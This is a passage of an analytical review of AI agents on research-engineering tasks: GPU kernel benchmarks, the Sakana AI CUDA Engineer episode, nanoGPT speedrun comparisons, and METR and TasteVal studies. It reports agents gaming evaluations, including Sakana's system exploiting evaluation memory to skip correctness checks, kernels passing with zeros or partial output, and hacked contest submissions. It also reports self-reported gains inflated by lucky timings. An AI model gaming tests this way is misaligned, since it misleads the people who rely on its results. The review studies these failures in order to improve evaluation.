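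All the models tested in RECLAIM were released after the benchmark's papers, so they may have memorised code released with those papers. Salunkhe and colleagues warn that this could inflate the results for papers with released code, which may account for part of the difference between 41% and 15%. In AutoExperiment, agents could often write a single missing function without reading the paper, perhaps because they remembered the public code or because the surrounding code gave them enough clues. RECLAIM's developers can rebuild the benchmark from each year's conferences, and could then test models on papers that appeared after training ended.

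## Do the GPU kernels that agents write hold up?

Kernels are much quicker to test than replications. People have reported speedups from a few per cent to more than a hundredfold. Some of the largest came from kernels that skipped most of the computation, and others from correct kernels that replaced unusually slow code.

### Why a custom kernel can be faster

Most researchers write neural networks in PyTorch, a software library that runs each operation with a ready-made kernel. Suppose a network adds two arrays and then sets all negative results to zero. PyTorch normally launches one kernel for each step. The first reads two numbers from the GPU's main memory and writes their sum, and the second reads the sum back and writes the final value. That is five trips to memory per element. A fused kernel does both steps and keeps the sum inside the core between them, so it needs only three trips.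 The arithmetic takes almost no time, so the fused kernel can be up to 5/3, or about 1.67, times as fast.

PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, makes many such fusions automatically, so an agent has to find ones the compiler missed. An agent can also adapt a kernel to the chip, for instance by splitting the work into enough pieces to keep every core busy.

The largest savings come from skipping needless work. A diagonal matrix is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, so multiplying it by another matrix only means scaling each row of the other matrix by the matching diagonal entry. The obvious PyTorch code builds the full diagonal matrix, zeros included, and does a complete matrix multiplication.

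### The fastest possible time

A GPU can't finish an operation before it has moved the necessary data and done the necessary arithmetic, which sets a lower bound on the time:

minimum time = the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (arithmetic operations ÷ peak arithmetic speed)

Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* recommends this calculation for ruling out impossible results. The paper lists the H100's peak rates as 3.35 trillion bytes per second and about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

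*KernelAgent*, which describes an agent system built by PyTorch's developers, gives the example of multiplying a matrix of 2,048 rows and 1,048,576 columns by a vector. At two bytes per number, the matrix takes up 4.29 billion bytes and the vector about 2 million. Reading them takes at least 1.28 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes only about 0.004 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth limits the kernel's speed.

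The kernel from torch.compile took 2.09 milliseconds. Reading the matrix at the chip's maximum memory rate takes 1.28 milliseconds, so a correct kernel on this chip can be at most 1.63 times as fast (2.09 ÷ 1.28). A tenfold speedup would require reading memory at six times the maximum rate. If an agent reported one, either its kernel skipped most of the matrix or the timer was wrong.

Checking a kernel's speed against the physical bound won't show whether the baseline was weak. A kernel for the diagonal matrix can be 50 times faster than PyTorch's code without exceeding any physical limit, because PyTorch's code does so much unnecessary work.

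### From a working kernel to a fast one

KernelAgent writes in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programs that is simpler than CUDA, Nvidia's own. It starts from a kernel that already gives the right output, then repeats this cycle:

1. It runs the kernel under a profiler, a tool that measures how busy the memory and the arithmetic units are and what the cores are waiting for.
2. A language model reads the measurements, identifies the bottleneck and proposes fixes for that type of GPU.
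3. Several workers each write and compile a version with a different fix.
4. A test program compares every output with PyTorch's and discards the wrong ones.
5. It times the remaining kernels over 100 repetitions.
6. The model writes down why each fix worked or failed, and the best few kernels go into the next round.

By keeping several kernels, the system avoids some of the problems of the greedy keep-or-restore rule.

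On the matrix–vector task, the first working kernel took 9.52 milliseconds. It used so much of each core's fastest storage that few pieces of work could run at once, and the cores waited for memory. Three rounds of repairs cut the time to 4.03 milliseconds. The agent then changed the design so that each of the 2,048 rows had its own small program, which cut the time to 1.95 milliseconds.

Claude Opus 4.5 on its own, without profiler data, got no lower than 3.20 milliseconds in eight rounds. KernelAgent also used Opus 4.5, and PyTorch attributes the difference between the two results largely to hardware feedback. But KernelAgent had four workers per round, while the model on its own had one attempt per round, so the extra attempts may explain part of the difference.

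### KernelBench and its weak points

Most published speedups are measured on KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks that Stanford researchers released in 2025. Level 1 has 100 single operations, Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, and Level 3 has 50 whole networks. A kernel passes if its output is close enough to PyTorch's on random inputs. Its speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

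"Close enough" turned out to be too generous. The test accepts a number if

|PyTorch's number − kernel's number| ≤ *t* + *t* × |kernel's number|

where *t* is 0.01 for 16-bit arithmetic. If all the right answers are smaller than 0.01, an array of zeros passes. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that zeros pass on four of the first 60 tasks.

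One of these tasks is softmax, which turns each row of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The rows have 393,216 entries, so the average probability is about 0.0000025. One kernel applied softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, which made each row add up to 384. It passed with a speedup of 1.74, and for two days the team considered it their best result. Another kernel filled in only 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283. The team investigated that kernel only because memory limits the speed of softmax, which makes a 283-fold gain impossible. Nobody had trained or prompted the models to exploit the test, so these may have been ordinary bugs that the test rewarded.

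KernelBench also tests too few inputs. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that it draws five random inputs, all of the same size. A kernel that processes numbers in blocks can mishandle leftover elements at other sizes and still pass. In a trial on 24 kernels, a stricter test with varied inputs caught all nine faulty ones and accepted the 15 correct ones. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) compared a strict checker with the standard one. The two disagreed 1,501 times, and 1,487 of those disagreements went the same way, evidently with the strict checker rejecting kernels the standard one accepted.

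Timing causes other errors. Dozens of tasks took only microseconds, so the fixed time needed to launch a kernel could exceed the time spent on the work itself. The Stanford lab enlarged these tasks, in one case increasing the running time from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Some kernels did their work in a different queue from the one being timed, so the timer stopped too early.

Many of the baselines were slow. METR filtered out 43 tasks for various faults, including some whose answer was always the same. The Stanford lab repaired most faulty tasks but kept some redundant operations because real code contains them too. Keeping them is reasonable, since engineers benefit when an agent removes waste. But an agent can get a large speedup on such a task just by noticing the waste, so the speedup doesn't show that it can write a better kernel than an expert.

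Better checks help. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat* describes KernelGuard, which combines fixed rules, hardware limits and a language-model judge. The share of hacked submissions in live kernel contests fell from 3.45% to 0.37% after the organisers adopted it, though these figures count only detected hacks. A mathematical proof is a stronger check. At PLDI 2026, a programming languages conference, researchers presented formally verified kernels, written almost entirely by coding agents, for all 100 Level 1 tasks. Verification removes the doubt about untested inputs, but it doesn't guarantee that the kernels are fast.

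### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI said its agents wrote kernels 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch's. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sakana's system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks, but the median speedup was only 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x on all 250. The paper claims speedups of at least 50x for a few operations, including diagonal matrix multiplication.

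Sakana published the kernels, so outsiders could inspect them. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some and found that the system had exploited the evaluation code. Sakana admitted the fault within four days. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

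The Stanford lab's list of common hacks includes one of this kind, a kernel that does nothing. The evaluation program reads the kernel's output from memory that still holds PyTorch's answer, so it compares that answer with itself and finds a perfect match. The kernel also runs very fast because it has no work to do.

Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the company's AI CUDA Engineer had "cheated" and that the real gain was 10% to 100%, based on preliminary results, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That would be a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times.

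In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) followed with a more careful paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new system on the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 and got an average speedup of 3.13, which fell to 1.49 when they excluded 88 flawed tasks. The excluded tasks included the diagonal matrix multiplication, where the new kernel was 51 times faster than PyTorch. Another applied softmax to a single number, which always gives 1, so the kernel inserted the 1 and ran 124 times faster.

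They relied partly on Claude Sonnet 3.7 to decide which baselines were inefficient, and they excluded about twice as many tasks as METR did. Another reviewer would probably get a different average, but more than half of the apparent gain came from tasks that a reasonable person could reject.

At least one outside team has since reviewed Sakana's archive. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) compares its results with Sakana's on 59 tasks. For each task, the reviewers took the fastest supposedly correct kernel and moved to the next fastest if that one gamed the test or merely called PyTorch. They read the code but kept Sakana's timings.

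### KernelAgent and AlphaLab

Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) complain in *AgentKernelArena* that most public evidence about agents and kernels still consists of hand-picked demonstrations on single kernels. KernelAgent's developers instead report results for all 100 Level 1 tasks. On an H100, KernelAgent's kernels were on average 1.56 times as fast as torch.compile's, and they were faster on 65 of the tasks.

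The developers ran torch.compile in its default mode, which is not its most thorough. For Level 1, torch.compile is also often a weaker baseline than ordinary PyTorch. In Sakana's February 2025 results, the median Level 1 speedup was 1.13x over ordinary PyTorch but 2.53x over torch.compile, so the compiler often made single operations slower. Comparing each kernel with the faster of the two would have been a stricter test.

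PyTorch also reports that the kernels reach 89% of the hardware limit. This figure is the higher of two profiler readings, the share of peak memory throughput and the share of peak arithmetic throughput. It measures how busy the chip was, so a kernel that reads the same data twice can score as high as one that reads it once. On the matrix–vector task, the chip's specification allows a minimum time of 1.28 milliseconds. The best kernel took 1.95 milliseconds, so it ran at 66% of the possible speed.

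The developers did all these measurements themselves. They released the code and some of the kernels. They also tested 12 kernels on 144 input shapes and found similar speedups, which makes it less likely that the kernels work only at one size.

Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much higher average speedup in *ALPHALAB*, their paper on a research agent from the bank Morgan Stanley. They found that kernels written by GPT-5.2 ran on average 4.4 times as fast as torch.compile's, and that the best kernel ran 91.4 times as fast. The kernels ran on average 3.47 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch.

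A few extreme results raise this average a lot. The paper highlights speedups of 91x for a fused normalisation step, about 75x for a sum and about 70x for the diagonal matrix. If all three belong to GPT-5.2's 110 correct kernels, they account for about half of the summed speedups, and the other 107 average about 2.3x. PyTorch's figure is a geometric mean, which gives outliers less weight because it multiplies the speedups instead of adding them.

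The speedup on the sum is harder to explain than the one on the diagonal matrix. Summing numbers takes almost no arithmetic, but each number has to be read once, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. A 75-fold gain is possible only if torch.compile's kernel used less than 1.4% of the available bandwidth. This can happen when a task is so small that fixed overhead takes up most of the time, but then the speedup would shrink on larger inputs.

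The choice of tasks probably raised the average speedup too. GPT-5.2 attempted 119 of 200 tasks. Its handwritten convolutions ran at 0.05 to 0.73 times the speed of the existing ones, and in its notes it told later workers not to attempt any more. Skipping them saved money but kept likely failures out of the average. Hogan and colleagues measured the published speedups themselves and released their code.

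Agarwal and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.6, against a stricter standard. They compared its kernels with the fastest of three PyTorch baselines on an A100, then checked and timed each kernel that appeared faster again in a separate process. GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of 56 tasks and beat the baseline on 22, with a median speedup of 1.235× among those 22, so the typical kernel gained less or nothing. Three of the faster kernels were convolutions, which AlphaLab's agents had given up on.

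### A contest with outside judges

The FlashInfer AI Kernel Generation Contest at MLSys 2026, a conference on machine-learning systems, provided better evidence. FlashInfer is a library of kernels for running language models, and its production kernels served as baselines. Entrants submitted code, and the organisers ran it on their own B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, give the score for each kernel:

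score = average of (FlashInfer's time ÷ kernel's time) over all test inputs, or 0 if any output is wrong

Each operation had between 19 and 128 test inputs, so a kernel that worked at only one size would score nothing.

In the CUDA kernel agent contest at MLSys 2026, a University of Washington team placed first among the fully autonomous entries for Gated Delta Net, a form of linear attention, and second among the agent-assisted ones. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) write in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* that the assisted entry placed "behind the hands-off one". But the organisers evaluated the two approaches separately, according to the contest page (MLSys, 2026), so the placings do not show which kernel was faster.

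Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 did all the programming for both entries. A person told the agent what to try next in the assisted entry, usually in one sentence, while the agent decided this itself in the autonomous entry. The win is good evidence that an agent can produce a competitive kernel without such directions, but it doesn't prove that the directions were useless.

A team from Baidu, the Chinese technology company, found the opposite when it compared both approaches itself:

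| Operation | Speedup over FlashInfer, with human direction | Speedup over FlashInfer, autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 29.68 | 14.54 |
| Choosing which tokens to attend to | 18.05 | 3.81 |
| Gated Delta Net, reading the prompt | 13.70 | 1.03 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.62 | 0.27 |
| Gated Delta Net, generating text | 1.12 | 0.83 |

Shui and colleagues conclude that expert direction and good reference code remain critical. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human help, because the autonomous agents also used a different search system, LoongFlow. Baidu measured the results itself under the contest's rules, and they are not official scores.

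Their speedups also depend heavily on the baseline. The kernel that was 13.7 times as fast as FlashInfer's was 21,078 times as fast as the PyTorch reference, which was written to define the correct output, not to run fast.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that the organisers measured its agent-written mixture-of-experts kernel at 1.71 times FlashInfer's speed. The best score in the agent-assisted category was 1.68, but the team could not receive a prize because of eligibility rules related to US export controls. The organisers sent the 1.71 figure by email, so readers have to trust the team's account of it.

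| Source | Baseline | Speedup | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues, February 2025 | Ordinary PyTorch | Median 1.34, later found to include invalid kernels | Sakana |
| Lange and colleagues, September 2025 | Ordinary PyTorch | Mean 1.49 after exclusions | Sakana |
| PyTorch | Default torch.compile | Geometric mean 1.56 | The developers |
| Hogan and colleagues | torch.compile | Mean 4.40 | The developers |
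| Agarwal and colleagues | Fastest of three PyTorch baselines | Median 1.235 on 22 of 56 tasks | The researchers, with a second check |
| *Agentic Kernel Optimization* | FlashInfer | 1.71 on one operation | The contest organisers |

### Kernels in production software

A kernel that scores well on a benchmark can still fail in a working system. *FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with good scores routinely become slower in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. In these programs, kernels have to handle different input sizes, run on several GPUs and work with software that handles data differently. Small numerical errors also matter more. *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization* (2026) studies cases in which a kernel passes its own test but changes the model's answer from right to wrong.

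Some agent-written kernels have nevertheless reached production libraries. LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026) describes a project that adapts the methods of KDA, a winning system in the MLSys contest, to SGLang. The project tracks ten kernel tasks for diffusion models, which generate images, and SGLang has merged at least one of the resulting kernels. A merge is a stronger endorsement than a benchmark score because the maintainers have to deal with any faults. However, LMSYS is closely involved in SGLang's development, so the merge is not an independent endorsement.

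Even a sound kernel may barely change a model's total running time. The time saved depends on how much of the total the operation takes:

share of total time saved = operation's share of total time × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup)

A kernel with the median speedup of 1.235 cuts total running time by 0.6% if its operation takes 3% of that time, and by 7.6% if it takes 40%. Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven workloads and found that language models spent most of their time on matrix multiplication and attention, whose kernels experts have already tuned heavily. The remaining operations that an agent could improve took 9% to 17% of the time. Agents beat the baseline on fewer than half of these, so the researchers expect an overall gain of about 1%. For a recommendation model, where such operations took 58% of the time, they estimate 8.6%.

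The estimate for language models assumes that agents can't improve attention. That is plausible for standard attention, but Baidu's agents made their largest gains on newer forms of attention, where FlashInfer's kernels evidently had much more room for improvement.

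## How do agents compare with people on a fixed, measured task?

Measuring a kernel's speedup compares an agent's work with existing code, not with a person's. To compare agents with people, researchers can give both the same task and limit the time or money each may spend. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks such as speeding up a kernel or a fine-tuning script. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, the people were slightly ahead. With a total of 32 hours spread over separate attempts, of which only the best counted, the people scored twice as high as the best agent.

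Two hours gives a person little time to understand unfamiliar code and run experiments, whereas an agent can start trying changes within minutes. The agents used models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the scores are now out of date. But the pattern raised the question of at what budget, if any, people overtake the agents, which later studies have tried to answer with newer models.

### Eighteen models on the nanoGPT speedrun

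In August 2026, Prime Intellect published a comparison of 18 models on the optimizer track of the nanoGPT speedrun. It covers 153 runs without internet access, each on a machine with eight H200s. To claim a record, an agent needed an average loss below 3.27859 over eight seeds that it could not change.

No people attempted the task under these conditions. Prime Intellect instead compared the agents with the best public entry, which needed 2,600 steps. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290, and the best of them, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726. Its share of the gap closed is therefore:

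(3,290 − 2,726) ÷ (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 ÷ 690 = 81.7%

Both ends of the gap are slightly uncertain. The 2,600-step human entry was still waiting for approval when Prime Intellect used it. The speedrun's organisers had accepted the starting recipe at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's test. If the human entry also needed 40 extra steps to pass that test, Fable would have closed 87% of the gap.

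Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the results for every model, including these six:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 811 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 292 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, in Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 713 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 427 | 3.0 |
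| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 963 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 185 | 1.1 |

Fable's run lasted three times as long as Opus 5's, which accounts for some of its lead. After 24 hours Fable was only 35 steps ahead. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps at that point, so the 24-hour results can't be used to rank Fable and Opus 5. GPT-5.5 was 224 steps behind Fable, which is a large enough gap to separate those two. The final results also favour models that had one lucky run, because Prime Intellect continued only each model's most promising run.

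The number of experiments explains little of the difference between models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than Fable and finished 316 steps behind.

Claude's 2,930 steps beat the human record in Prime Intellect's supervised experiment in May, but the record then improved, and three months later the same result would have closed only 52% of the gap. GPT-5.5 did much worse in a single day without other people's entries than it had in May with them.

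### What the stronger models did differently

Prime Intellect found that the models mostly had the same ideas and differed in how they tested them. Weaker models dropped an idea after testing it with one seed, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalisation, a useful technique, because of its own scaling bugs. The weaker models also discarded gains that were too small to set a record alone, although several such gains together might have.

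Stronger models tested borderline ideas on three seeds and ran all eight only when the result looked worth confirming. Each time they added a change, they ran ablations on the rest of the recipe and dropped the parts that had stopped helping. For example, Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms behind its previous record because a new kind of normalisation had made them useless.

The stronger models also went back to ideas that had failed, since a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Opus 5 set a record by retuning an old optimizer setting for its new recipe. When Fable could no longer find single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful individually but useful together, which the keep-or-restore rule does not allow.

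The agents also differed in how they dealt with noise. Their instructions gave a slightly high estimate of the seed noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42 runs, the agent also discovered the much smaller variation between training runs with the same seed, which the instructions deliberately left out. Knowing this, an agent can train two recipes from the same seed, so that most of the random variation affects both equally, and detect a smaller difference with the same compute. Careful measurement probably helped, but a stronger model might have done better even without it.

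Some agents tried out ideas in small simulations before using GPU time on them. In Kimi K3's simulation of the Muon optimizer, the strengths of an update's directions ranged from 0.68 to 1.13 with the usual coefficients. K3 hypothesized that making the strengths more equal would help, and it found coefficients that brought them all to between 0.999 and 1.001. When it trained a model with these coefficients, the loss was 0.002 higher than before, and K3 revised its hypothesis.

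### Few new ideas, from agents or people

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning recipes kept the learning rate high for longer, limited the size of updates or averaged the weights near the end of training, all of which resemble published techniques. Removing internet access seemed to make the models slightly more creative, but not enough to change this result. Prime Intellect does not know whether the lack of new methods is due to the speedrun or a real limit of the models.

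An agent without internet access can still use published work from its training data. METR saw this when it started agents from a November 2024 speedrun record. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements and named one that people had made after that date. METR excluded those runs from its results. Prime Intellect's agents may also have used some methods from their training data, which had different cutoff dates for different models.

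People also borrow most of their ideas. In April 2026, METR published a classification of the first 77 records on the speedrun's main track, where the shortest training time wins. A researcher used Claude Code to sort the records by where each idea came from and how obvious it was.

| Origin of the idea | Combined speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7× | Using the FlashAttention 3 library |
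| Adapted from existing work | 3.0× | Skip connections taken from image networks |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6× | Muon |

Successive speedups multiply, so the product of the three figures is roughly the total speedup of 31. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, when contestants were mostly catching up with published research. Since January 2025, a third of the records have been inventions.

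Four of the 77 records credit an AI system along with a person. Hiverge improved how work is split between GPUs, Locus combined several operations into one kernel, and Aster improved how kernels use memory. Station changed the learning-rate schedule and trained on shorter texts at first. It also found that the compiled code had not been applying one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions shallow or moderate, and either imported or adapted.

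Four records are too few to show that agents are less inventive than people. If a third of recent records are inventions, four records picked at random would include no inventions about 20% of the time ((2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20). The METR researcher also points out that nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed, how much compute the systems used or how closely people directed them.

### The budget at which people become cheaper

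In July 2026, METR proposed a measure that includes these costs, called the expenditure horizon. METR plots improvement against money spent, once for people and once for an agent. The agent usually gains quickly at first and then levels off, while people improve more steadily. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross, above which people get more improvement for the money than the agent does.

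Running a successful agent a second time adds less than the first run did. METR compares research to apple picking, in which an agent can reach only the lower branches. Once it has picked those apples, more runs add little, while people can climb higher. If agents eventually keep improving as steadily as people do, the curves will never cross and there will be no horizon.

METR first estimated what it costs people to reduce training time by 1%. It interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records, which had taken them 142 hours and reduced training time by a total of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. These estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, so METR multiplied them by 1.58 to match what the contestants remembered, giving about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which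 METR rounded to $2,500. Because of the adjustment, the two methods are not independent evidence for this figure.

METR then had six models start from record 78, which trained the small GPT model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100s and spend up to $10,000 over five days. The estimated horizons ranged from zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300.

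If human work costs $2,500 for each 1% improvement in the time, $3,300 would buy about 1.3%, and Opus 4.8 achieved the same for that amount. With $10,000, people would be expected to improve the time by 4%, while Opus 4.8 finished with an improvement of about 1.5% (1.3 seconds) and GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

METR measured those gains by rerunning each solution at least 40 times. The agents' own records showed larger gains because they included lucky timings, which are more likely when an agent tries many variants, and GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but when retested, their final versions were no faster than the starting point.

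The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only changes that accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's confirmed speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer particularly liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent had found by studying the timings in its training logs. The maintainer rejected a rule that froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. The rule saved time but was fitted so closely to this particular target that it would be of little use elsewhere.

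The human side of the comparison is the less certain one. One of the two contestants spent another 500 hours or so over a year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this adds 28 hours to each, more than the average of 24 hours that METR counted for the six records. The estimate also leaves out most of the work behind borrowed ideas and the time of people who never set a record. METR therefore recalculated the horizons for other human costs:

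| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Changing the assumption by a factor of 10 changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120 and, at the cheapest rate, reverses the order of the two models, so the horizon is a poor estimate of how much human work an agent can replace. The retested gains of 1% and 1.5% don't depend on the assumption and are much more reliable.

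The agents' costs could also fall. Experiments made up 70–90% of spending in most runs, and METR thinks its harness used GPUs wastefully. It expects a better harness to save money without changing the horizon much or finding a larger speedup. The contestants had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on GPUs for all their records, and one told METR that they were limited by ideas rather than computing power.

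### Experts and agents on the same new problems

Prime Intellect and METR compared agents with the public record of a contest. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, instead recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and gave people and models the same eight new problems. These include choosing training data, training language models and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn withhold the details to keep solutions out of training data, so outsiders can't check the tasks.

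TasteVal measures how well a researcher chooses experiments and learns from the results. To separate this from programming skill, the expert or model only describes each experiment. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. It is not told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100 within a 120-hour period. The final score comes from test data that the expert or model never sees.

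The main result is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the best expert needed ÷ GPU hours the model needed to reach the same score

If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach their final score and a model matched that score after 20, the multiplier would be 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, equivalent to matching a 40-hour result in about 17 hours.

The margin is uncertain because results differed greatly between tasks. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 was probably ahead of the best expert, but perhaps only slightly. It refused one of the eight tasks, although leaving that task out for everyone hardly changes its score. On the other seven, Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68, with an interval from 0.76 to 3.81, so it may have done worse than the best expert.

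The experts had some advantages over the models. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and compared the best of at least two expert attempts on each task with the average of six attempts by a model. However, the experts could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results, as many researchers now would.

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of it salary. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that models could do better still if their attempts cost as much as the experts'. In a test on six of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0 did better when it had to think for longer between experiments, though the improvement was within the margin of error.

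The speed at which recent models reach a given score has improved much faster than their final scores. Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, relative to the experts', have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends are possible if scores rise slowly late in an attempt, because a slightly better model can then match the expert's final score many hours earlier and still finish only a little higher.

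Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having Claude Fable 5.0 check 540 of the models' final submissions against the literature. None contained a new component. Neither did the experts' submissions, of which 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined published parts and 8% changed one of the parts. An expert with 40 GPU hours evidently doesn't invent new methods either, so the models' failure to do so in this test is weak evidence about their limits.

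The experts were still better at one thing, telling real improvements from noise. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed. Prime Intellect's best agents were more careful about noise, perhaps because their instructions covered it and required eight runs for a record.

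A clear score probably helps the models. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, so the model had to devise its own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts in this comparison had known how they would be scored. They would probably have done worse too under the same conditions as the model.

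### Why all of these results can be true

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. The strongest results came from Fable 5 and Opus 5.5, neither of which METR tested in July. All three studies tested Claude Opus 4.8, and it didn't clearly beat people in any of them.

| Task | Human standard | Result of Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer speedrun, August 2026 | Best public entry, 2,600 steps | 39.4% of the gap closed in three days |
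| Main speedrun from record 78, July 2026 | $2,500 of work per 1% | 1.5% faster; better value than people up to about $3,300 |
| TasteVal, October 2026 | Best expert on each task | Multiplier of 0.84, with an interval from 0.45 to 1.78 |

The starting point also matters. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8% from Prime Intellect's starting recipe, but cut training time by only 1.5% from record 78. Steps and seconds are different measures, but one would expect a larger gain from the easier start. Prime Intellect began with a recipe that people had already shown how to shorten by 690 steps. METR began with one that contestants had been improving for almost two years, so most of the obvious changes had already been made. For the same reason, METR estimates that an original idea takes about eight times as much work as a borrowed one for each 1% of speedup.

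The human effort behind the comparison differs even more. TasteVal compares a model with one expert who has a few days to work on an unfamiliar problem. The speedrun record took 38 contributors two years and, by METR's estimate, 1,650 hours of work. People can read each other's entries and build on them, whereas most of Prime Intellect's agents worked alone from the same starting recipe. An agent can therefore beat the best of a few experts over 40 GPU hours and still do worse than a community of people who share their work. The RE-Bench results were similar on a smaller scale, with people pulling ahead of agents as the time allowed increased.

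Prime Intellect mentions an even lower result from the company Intology. On Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, agents given about 2.7 days on eight H100s recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress. This figure and Fable's 81.7% are shares of different stretches of human progress and come from different models, so they don't contradict each other.

The studies also count different resources. TasteVal's multiplier includes GPU time but not the computing used to run the model itself. METR's horizon measures both in dollars, and Prime Intellect's ranking includes neither. A company short of GPUs would care most about TasteVal's measure, while one deciding whether to hire a researcher would need something closer to METR's.

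### Newer models, and people who work with them

Researchers are more likely to use an agent than to compete with one. For the pilot in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave participants eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so this figure measures the improvement between the two models, not the total benefit of using one.

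METR has since added a constrained version of the speedrun, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to its tests of unreleased models. METR (2026) used it as one of five tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR (2026) then judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", mainly because of strong results on the same task. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of both evaluations before METR approved them, and METR also relied on information from the company.

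Prime Intellect's comparison and TasteVal both predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so their results probably understate what the best public models can now do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

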